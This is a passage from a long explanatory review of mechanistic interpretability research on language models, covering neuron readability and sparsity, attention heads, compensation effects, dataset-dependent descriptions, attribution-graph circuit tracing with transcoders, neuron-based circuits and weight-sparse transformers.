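These results come from people outside Goodfire, so they are a useful second source of evidence that neurons are readable, though they don't retest Goodfire's descriptions. They also suggest fixing the omission in Transluce's catalogue by recording what each neuron writes alongside what makes it fire. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by considering the passages that activated each one most strongly, its automated description and its J-lens readout.

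### Hundreds of thousands of neurons per token

A reader with a description of every neuron would still have to decide how many to consult for one answer. Tigges and colleagues had shown that removing one model's weakest activations barely worsened its predictions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) extended that test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

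inneratom-ai fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9%, as in the Goodfire paper, and measured how many of its most strongly activated neurons each model had to keep at each token. Google's Gemma 3 models needed a smaller share as they grew, down from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed at each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

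For a prompt of 20 tokens, that makes 20 × 286,000, or about 5.7 million firings. Reading about each for one minute, the pace assumed earlier for describing GPT-2 XL by hand, would take one person about 46 working years. The other families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, show the same direction but not the same steepness:

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Firings on a 20-token prompt |
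|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 0.28 to 5.7 million |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 0.62 to 3.7 million |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 0.9 to 2.1 million |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 2.4 to 3.4 million |

The 5.7 million firings need fewer than 5.7 million descriptions, because the largest Gemma 3 model has only about 1.3 million neurons and many of them fire at several tokens. A narrow question can also be answered without reading about all the firings. Arora and colleagues needed only about a hundred neurons to explain why a model produced a plural verb. The full 5.7 million firings are needed to preserve the model's predictions on text in general, including everything it has learned about grammar, tone and subject matter.

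It may also overstate how many neurons are needed. Ranking activations by strength is a crude way to choose which to keep, and a method that measured their effects might need fewer. A limit of 2.9% is also stricter for better models. It allows a small model with a loss of 3.0 an increase of 0.087, but a large model with a loss of 2.0 an increase of only 0.058. This difference could explain some of the growth, but probably not a twentyfold increase.

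inneratom-ai also questions whether the Goodfire result is typical. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called a router chooses which of the small blocks, or experts, will process each token. Tigges and colleagues left one expert that is always on untouched. Once this shared expert is counted, inneratom-ai finds that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the Goodfire rule, compared with the 7.8% in the experts that Goodfire pruned. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the share needed down to 12%.

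The router can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If an expert receives mostly words about animals, its neurons will fire most strongly on a narrow set of words. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items. The neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the grouping. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, and the result may not hold there because routing depends much less on what the token is.

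This is the first LessWrong post from a little-known group, and the group asks for corrections, especially from Goodfire. The title also claims more than the measurements support. The group measured how many neurons a model uses, but not whether anyone can understand them, and a model could have 286,000 active neurons that all have obvious meanings. The group says it will test Cammarata's 90% figure in a separate labelling study.

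### Combinations and connections

Nanda's worry about neurons for pointed objects and socks, which Hindustan Times reported, also applies to ordinary computation. Suppose a later neuron fires only when the stream contains more than 1 unit of what it reads, and two earlier neurons each contribute 0.6. Neither is enough alone, but together they contribute 1.2 and activate the later neuron. Descriptions of the two earlier neurons would not show that it takes both.

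Testing every combination of neurons is impractical. If 286,000 neurons are active at one token, they form about 41 billion pairs, before counting larger groups. Researchers can use the model's weights to find the pairs that are likely to matter. The dot product of one neuron's output vector with a later neuron's reading vector measures how strongly the earlier neuron can drive the later one directly. Tigges and colleagues used connections when they grouped each neuron's functions into modes, so their account already goes beyond labeling neurons in isolation.

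Many weak connections can add up to a strong effect. Neurons' output vectors also overlap. By Meta's published dimensions, Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons writing to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, or 112 neurons per number, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles. A later neuron may fire because of one strong, relevant contribution or because many slightly relevant ones happen to point the same way.

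Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects well-trained models near their full capacity to use superposition to compress concepts in the residual stream, where the need is greater, but not in the MLP layers. She thinks superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth it. She bases this expectation on her work with toy models, not on measurements of large language models. If she is right, people could understand most neurons individually and still have trouble separating the signals that pass between them.

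The idea that groups of neurons represent concepts is much older than language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors in 1986. Hinton also showed that year that networks can learn distributed representations in which individual neurons still encode interpretable features. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman studied combinations of neurons in a small language network using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. This let him follow the network's state as it processed a sentence word by word.

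*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It used two measures of completeness (how accurately an explanation reflects the network's function) and a user study to measure interpretability (how understandable the explanation is). The most important principal components were more complete and more interpretable than the most important neurons.

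That is good evidence against neurons as the best units for explaining AlexNet, but weaker evidence about current language models, because AlexNet lacks the later architectural changes that Cammarata credits with making InceptionV1's last layer readable. Running the same comparison on his retrained network would help show whether those changes also let individual neurons explain the network more completely.

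Most neurons could be readable even if, as Jacob Hilton estimates, no one understands even 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Neurons' connections also help explain how both could be true. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron has 12,288 weights in its reading and writing vectors, or about 5.6 billion across all neurons. A short description of a neuron summarises when it fires, but omits almost everything in those weights about what drives it and what it affects.

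### Information that attention moves

Attention, which supplies MLP neurons with information from other tokens, consists of many small units called heads. At each token, a head gives that token and the earlier ones weights that add up to 1, then uses the weights to mix information from those tokens into the current one. An explanation of a head therefore has to cover both which tokens it weights heavily and what information it copies from them.

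Suppose a prompt begins "Ann lives in Dallas and Bob lives in Seattle", and then asks for the capital of the state where Bob lives. Neurons at "Dallas" may represent Texas, while others at "Seattle" represent Washington. Neurons at the end of the prompt may then use "Washington" to produce "Olympia". Even perfect descriptions of all these neurons would not explain how the model picked Seattle over Dallas. We would also need to know how attention connected Bob to the right city.

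A catalogue of MLP neurons would leave out the main parts of some of the best-known circuits in language models, which consist mainly of attention heads. Barez and colleagues mention two examples. The first is induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text has already contained "Mr Dursley", an induction head at a later "Mr" can use what followed last time to make "Dursley" more likely. The second is the circuit for indirect object identification, which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced in the smallest version of GPT-2. It uses 26 attention heads to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

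Looking at attention weights is not enough either. Researchers began to visualise them soon after transformers appeared, and by 2019 others were questioning whether they could explain a model's decisions. An attention head may give 90% of its weight to a token yet copy almost nothing useful from it. Later layers may also not use what it copied.

Tigges and colleagues define neurons as MLP units in the Goodfire paper and make their claims about those, so this gap is not a mistake. Llama 3.1 8B also has far fewer attention heads than neurons (1,024 compared with nearly half a million), and attention accounts for about a sixth of its weights. But each head handles many kinds of information, so one short description per head may not be enough.

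### Compensation after a component is removed

A neuron's description is more convincing when removing the neuron has the effect the description predicts. But removing one of two redundant neurons may not change the model's answer, as with noising. Suppose neurons A and B each add 3 to the score for "Austin", and a total of 2 is enough for the model to prefer it to "Houston". Removing A leaves 3, so the model still answers "Austin".

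In compensation, B adds nothing while A is working but adds 3 once A is removed. An experimenter who removes A sees no change in the answer either way, and so cannot tell whether B was already contributing. Measuring B's contribution before and after removing A would distinguish the two cases.

When Wang and colleagues disabled the attention heads that normally copy the right name in the circuit for indirect objects, other heads did much of the copying instead. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported a broader version of this compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Removing one attention layer caused another layer to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly disables units during training, so it would be an obvious explanation for the backups.

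Rescaling can also look like compensation. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block uses it as input. Suppose the stream is the sum of two contributions at right angles, one of length 3 and the other of length 4. The sum has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the contributions to 0.6 and 0.8. If an experimenter removes the contribution of length 3, rescaling shrinks the other from 4 to 1 instead of 0.8. It is now 25% larger after rescaling than it was before the removal, although the output of the component that produced it has not changed.

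Both effects complicate the measurements of sparsity. When Goodfire or inneratom-ai remove weak activations, they measure the rise in loss after the rest of the model has adjusted. The 2.9% may therefore understate what the discarded neurons do in the intact model. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes disabling many neurons to break a fact, which fits this concern but doesn't show whether the other neurons were already contributing or only began to after the first ones were disabled.

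Researchers can partly address this problem by removing neurons together as well as separately. They can also hold later components at their original activations while removing an earlier neuron, which prevents those components from adapting. This gives a better estimate of the neuron's direct contribution, but it puts the model in a state it would not normally reach.

### Descriptions that change with the dataset

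A description's good score on one dataset may depend more on the dataset than on the neuron. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an early language model from Google. Individual units in BERT seemed to encode simple concepts when the researchers looked at the sentences that activated them most strongly. But the apparent concept could change with sentences from another dataset, and the units were encoding something more complicated.

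The illusion arose partly because common datasets cover only narrow slices of possible English. If a dataset contains a thousand questions about cricket and none about baseball, a unit that responds to any sport with bats may look like a cricket unit. The geometry of BERT's internal representations also contributed. The illusion affected combinations of units too, so switching from neurons to learned directions does not necessarily avoid it.

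Shone and Dunlap list this result among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons. It is still a reason to test descriptions on several datasets, but it doesn't show that descriptions of neurons in modern models are illusions. The text-writing test in the Goodfire paper suggests that many are not, though the test could miss a neuron's second use.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the issue of prompts in a reply to Goodfire. The post goes back to one of the original reasons for studying transformers from the inside, which was that people keep discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful capabilities, even years after training. Such capabilities may depend on unusual prompts. If a relevant phrase appears once in a trillion tokens, a sample of ten billion has only about a 1% chance of containing it. A neuron's description may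 then be accurate on nearly all text and wrong on the prompt that someone most wants to understand.

testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the major laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques would work on models whose architectures are secret. The post nevertheless expects at least some of the work to transfer, and calls it detailed and well thought through.

### Does each explained neuron make the next one easier?

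In passages quoted by thezvi, Cammarata gives a reply that applies to several of these gaps. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw or a crossword, because each explanation constrains the others. A model's size then becomes an advantage, because each neuron researchers describe gives them more evidence about those that remain. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which he thinks are easier to recognise. He concludes that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about most.

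A neuron's activations alone might not show whether "river banks" or "financial banks" describes it better, but its connections can. If the neurons that drive it detect loans and interest rates, and it makes the model more likely to output "deposit", then "financial banks" fits better.

His argument is especially relevant to concepts such as deception. Cammarata thinks a researcher who looked only for one neuron or direction that represents deception would miss important details, because the smaller parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour may not look like deception individually. With a map of the whole network, a researcher could find those parts and see how they fit together. This might be most of what interpretability needs, though he labels that idea highly speculative.

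Unlike a crossword, which is designed to have one solution, neuron descriptions are loose enough that several sets might fit about equally well. If the same AI model writes them all from the same corpus, they may also share mistakes, so their agreement would be poor evidence that they are right. Describing more neurons would do little to explain attention unless the map included attention heads.

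Researchers could test Cammarata's claim. They could describe a random 10% of a model's neurons, then 50%, then 90%, and give an AI agent the descriptions of each new neuron's neighbours. If explanations constrain one another, the agent should need fewer experiments per neuron as more neurons are described, and its descriptions should better predict activations and the effects of ablation on unseen text. A control group would receive the same number of descriptions with the labels shuffled. If the shuffled descriptions helped just as much, the improvement would not come from the connections.

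Researchers could also plant errors by replacing 1% of the correct descriptions with plausible wrong ones, then check whether an agent finds them because they conflict with neighbouring descriptions. If the agent instead revised the neighbouring descriptions to match the errors, the map would be less reliable than it looked.

Neither experiment would show that mapping everything is easier than studying one part. Testing that would require two teams with the same computing budget and a model with a deliberately hidden behaviour. One team would map as much of the network as it could, while the other searched directly for the behaviour. Both would then predict what the model does on new prompts, including some unlike those in the corpus used to describe the neurons.

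## Tracing the circuit behind one answer

To explain one answer, a researcher needs to map only the units that mattered for that answer and the connections between them, not the whole network. Anthropic published two papers on this approach in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which units influenced which others on one prompt, and by how much.

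In the introductory example, Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital, or it could have simply memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

### Choosing the prompt and the output

An analyst has to choose a prompt and an output to explain. For the Dallas prompt, the obvious choice of output is the logit, or score, of "Austin". Arora and colleagues instead used the sum of the five highest logits when they traced questions about state capitals. When they studied verbs, they used the difference between two logits, such as those of "are" and "is".

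This choice affects which units an analyst finds. A unit that raises the logit of every state capital by 2 helps explain why "Austin" scored well. But it contributes nothing to the difference between the "Austin" and "Sacramento" logits, so an analyst who traced that difference would not find it.

### Choosing the units: sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Anthropic's researchers considered neurons too polysemantic to be good units, so they trained a second network to supply features. The simplest network of this kind is a sparse autoencoder. It takes a vector *x* of the model's activations and turns it into a long list *z* of feature activations, most of them zero. It then rebuilds an approximation of *x*, written *x̂*, by multiplying each feature's direction by its activation and adding the results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*,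 give the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, λ times the sum of the feature activations, where the researchers choose λ.

For example, let *x* be (3, 4) and λ be 0.1. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild *x* perfectly with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 0.7. A dictionary with the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs only one activation of 5, for a penalty of 0.5. If the model often produces this vector, training favours the second dictionary. This is what we want if the vector represents one concept, but if it represents "Texas" and "capital city" occurring together, the autoencoder may learn one feature for the combination and hide how the model combines them.

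A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but leaves the MLP computation between that point and the next unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used transcoders, which receive an MLP layer's input and learn to produce its output. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The training objective has the same two parts:

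Σ ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* · ‖*d*‖ · *a*)

*y* is a layer's real MLP output and *ŷ* is the transcoder's version, and the first sum runs over the layers. The second sum runs over the features, where *a* is a feature's activation, ‖*d*‖ is the length of all its output vectors joined into one, and *c* is a constant. The function tanh rises towards 1 and levels off. When the number inside the brackets goes from 1 to 3, the penalty rises only from 0.76 to 0.995 (before multiplying by λ), whereas the autoencoder's penalty would triple. Training therefore does less to weaken features that are clearly active.

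Transcoders imitate a model's MLP layers imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Haiku. The largest uses about 235 features per token and still has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. When they replaced every MLP layer in a small 18-layer model with a 10-million-feature transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of the test prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest and the hardest.

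To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back the transcoder's error at each layer and token. If the real MLP output is 10 in some direction and the features supply 8, an error node supplies the other 2. They also reuse the original model's attention patterns and rescaling factors. The outputs then match the original model's exactly, but only because the researchers have filled in the difference. An error node can influence other nodes but has no inputs in the graph, and nobody can say what it means.

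### Computing the attributions

Once attention and rescaling are fixed, each feature's direct effect on the input to a later feature is simply proportional to its own activation. The strength of a link, or edge, is

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The weight measures how much one unit of the source's activation adds to the target's input through the residual stream and attention heads, but not through other features. Researchers compute the weights from all possible sources to one target by working backwards through the model once.

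Here are some invented numbers for a feature that makes the model more likely to output "Austin":

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.4 |

The edges add up to the feature's total input, 3.8. If the feature activates only when its input exceeds 3, it is active here but would turn off without the "Texas" feature, because its input would fall to 1.8.

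The "Dallas" feature has a direct edge of only 0.2, but it may also act through "Texas". To measure its total influence, Ameisen and colleagues rescale the edges entering each target, ignoring their signs, so that they add up to 1. They then multiply these shares along each path and add up the paths. "Texas" supplies 53% of the input to "say Austin". If "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", its influence through "Texas" is 0.8 × 53%, or 42%. The direct route adds another 5%.

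A real model can also mix methods like this. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku reasons in two steps on the Dallas prompt and also uses a shortcut in parallel.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. An algorithm removes the nodes and edges that have little influence on the chosen output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes, with a loss of about 20% in how much of the behaviour the graph explains. On one prompt that called for an acronym, different pruning thresholds gave these results:

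| Threshold | Nodes left | Share of important inputs accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The last column measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something the graph identifies, rather than from error nodes or nodes the algorithm removed, so it gives credit for partial explanations. A stricter score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. The two scores can differ a lot. If each step accounts for 90% of its inputs, five steps in a row account for only 59%.

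Cross-layer transcoders have their clearest advantage on the stricter score. On another prompt, they score 0.61 on it, compared with 0.37 for ordinary transcoders, which cover one layer each. On the less strict score, the two are nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. One reason for the advantage is that cross-layer transcoders produce shorter paths. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from one-layer transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the cross-layer graph, these were collapsed into features in layer 1.

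The shorter path is easier to read, but may misrepresent how the model works. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then strengthened each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph omits part of the computation.

### Grouping units into supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Analysts simplify it further by grouping features with similar roles into supernodes. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues combined features related to Texas into one supernode and made others for Dallas, capitals, saying a capital and saying "Austin". The resulting diagram has a path from Dallas to Texas to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin".

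Which differences an analyst can ignore depends on the prompt. In an acronym prompt about the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. All that mattered for the acronym was that the word starts with D, so the researchers treated the three as one. They also tried several automatic ways of grouping features, but none was good enough to replace doing it by hand. (Arora and colleagues have since built an automated pipeline.)

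Supernodes also make up for features that are too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that each "say 'during'" feature was active on only some of them. The features became narrower as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder may therefore reproduce the model more accurately but leave the analyst with more features to group.

Labelling and grouping features leaves a lot of room for judgement. An analyst who expects to find Texas will probably notice Texas features. Some features in a supernode may also have other meanings. For example, the "Michael Jordan" group in another graph includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. However, Lindsey and colleagues settled on their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust a group to fit the results.

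### Swapping Texas for California

The graph describes a model whose MLP layers consist of transcoder features and error nodes. To test whether Haiku works the same way, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features' contributions inside it.

The researchers first inhibited one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

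Then they tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer. They traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The swap is better evidence than inhibition alone, because disrupting a model can change its answer in many ways but is unlikely to produce the capital of California by accident. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, the swap should not produce "Sacramento", since the prompt still mentions Dallas. The swap also worked with places that are not US states, though these sometimes needed a stronger intervention, possibly because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

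Some of the other agreement between graphs and interventions is less informative, because the researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer have to match the graph's direct edges. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. In the methods paper, the researchers usually tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect, which could make a circuit look stronger than it is.

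Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests. When they removed one feature and measured the effect on another, the graph's influence scores ranked the effects fairly well (rank correlation 0.72). They then compared how the original model and the substitute responded to the same change. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A claim that one feature drives another a layer or two away is therefore better supported than a claim about a chain through the whole model.

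Haiku answers 36 + 59 using some features for the last digits and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly showed that the two parts of the calculation are largely separate, but it could not reliably predict the new last digit.

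### When tracing does not give a satisfying account

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried on one model. They describe the published examples as successes that still cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since collaborated on replications and extensions, and Neuronpedia, a site for sharing interpretability work, has published them. Anthropic has also released its tracing tools as open source.

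Error nodes cause some of the failures. In one test, Haiku refused a request to write a password-stealing program, which the user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The transcoder's training data probably included little text like this. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where unusual prompts are often important.

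The graph shows what information attention carried from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the first word. For example, one multiple-choice question asked what year the Second World War ended, and option B was 1945. The graph traced the answer "B" to features on the text of option B, but did not show how the model identified that option as correct.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them, so they are missing from the graph for a question about Michael Jordan. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This comparison works when an analyst already has some idea of what to compare.

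### Whether the learned features belong to the model

The features may also depend more on the second network than on the language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers they started from. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. An older design that uses the sparsity penalty above gave more stable results than TopK, a newer design that instead allows only a fixed number of active features.

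So two analysts could train two dictionaries and draw different graphs for the same Dallas prompt. This would not matter much if both graphs had a group of Texas features and swapping either group for California features produced "Sacramento". Texas would be well supported as the intermediate step, even though no single feature was. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of the features a model uses.

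Good scores provide little reassurance. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words had activated the feature. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in large models.

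A random network still processes the word "Dallas" in a fairly consistent way each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word. The description "the word Dallas" is then accurate, even though the network contains no information about Dallas. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to about chance. They also found that in trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider variety of words, while features in random models mostly stay tied to one word or a few. The standard scores don't capture this difference.

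Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each example combined about 20 of 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some features were much more common than others, four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. An autoencoder can apparently rebuild most of the data without finding the rarer features, which may include the ones an investigator is looking for.

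Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones on activations from real language models. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model. These close scores count a little less against fully trained autoencoders because the random parts did not always stay fully random. In one version, training could move each direction until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8, so up to 36% of its squared length could be learned.

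The second pair of scores affects how we should interpret the California swap. If researchers can also edit a model's answers using partly random features, a successful edit is weak evidence that the model uses those particular features. The swap is still good evidence that Haiku uses information about the state to choose the capital.

These studies tested sparse autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders, but the training objectives are similar enough that the same problems could arise. WeightLens and CircuitLens are one response. Researchers usually describe a feature from the texts that activate it, whereas WeightLens infers its meaning from the weights and CircuitLens from its interactions with other parts of the model. For instance, if a feature's reading vector closely matches the vector for "Dallas", the weights show that the word will tend to activate it, whichever texts the analyst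 has collected. For a feature that depends on context, the analyst also needs to know what other components contribute. Both approaches describe whatever features training produced, so neither makes the dictionary unique.

### Tracing with neurons

Neurons are already in the model, so they avoid the problem of uniqueness and leave no reconstruction error. The usual objection was that neuron circuits would be far too large, and Arora and colleagues tested this.

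They used four types of unfinished sentence in which the verb has to agree with the subject. The hardest are like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must match "athlete" and not the nearer "managers". For each type, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 new pairs to test it. To score a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

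faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged) / (full model − everything averaged)

For example, if the full model favours "are" by 4 points, the circuit alone favours it by 3.8, and averaging everything leaves no preference, then faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, averaging the circuit and keeping the rest, and called the resulting score completeness. If a preference of 0.2 points remains, completeness is 0.05. The best score is 0, which means that nothing outside the circuit can produce the preference.

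Two changes made neurons competitive. Earlier comparisons had treated each number in an MLP layer's output vector as a neuron. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons inside the layer and got circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also switched to an attribution method called RelP, which works backwards through the model once, while their version of the older method needed ten passes.

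RelP treats the model as if it were linear around one prompt, and needs a correction for gated neurons, which multiply two readings together. If the readings are 3 and 2, the neuron's activation is about 6. The standard calculation credits each reading with the full 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves each credit, so the contributions add up to the neuron's activation.

With about 200 neurons, faithfulness and completeness were nearly perfect, similar to those of circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Neurons were also competitive in two Gemma 2 models. But a small set of neurons can still make a complicated diagram because of the connections between them. Keeping about 100,000 edges among the most important neurons gave a faithfulness of just over 80%.

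Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found that transcoders substantially outperformed neurons on their measures. For the comparison, they set every neuron with an activation below a threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this is not a fair test of tracing with neurons, because Ameisen and colleagues never put all the neurons through the same gradient-based method. The results may also differ because Arora and colleagues compared circuit sizes on one narrow grammatical task, while Ameisen and colleagues scored how readable the units were and how well the graphs explained varied text.

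Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example with neurons. Their method picked out 257 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Anthropic's researchers had found in Haiku:

| Group | Neurons | Example of what one responds to or promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
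| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | "Is", when referring to state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

Finding such a similar account with a different model and a different kind of unit is encouraging. But the researchers chose these neurons by hand, knowing the earlier result, and left out more than 90% of those the method had found. Some labels are also loose, as the last row shows. Steering provides firmer support. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas neurons made it name other states' capitals. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

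### Training models with few weights

Another option is to build a language model whose circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.

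They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the average loss at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right choice a probability of about 86%. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models that predict text equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

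The circuit for quotation marks has just 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit explains both where attention goes and what it carries, which Anthropic's graphs do not.

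Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. To determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, their model averages a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting behavior on new inputs is much stronger evidence for a circuit than showing that it fits the prompts used to find it.

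For a given total size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models offer a better balance, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones of similar ability, and the researchers do not expect them ever to match frontier models. Parts of them are still hard to read, because concepts in the more complex circuits are spread over several nodes that have other uses. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one by one, far more than in dense models.

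To learn about dense models from sparse ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In an experiment similar to the California swap, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used small models with four layers. For frontier models, Gao and colleagues suggest bridging only a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal, because covering everything a model does would take too many resources.

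## Moving from one traced answer to claims about the whole model

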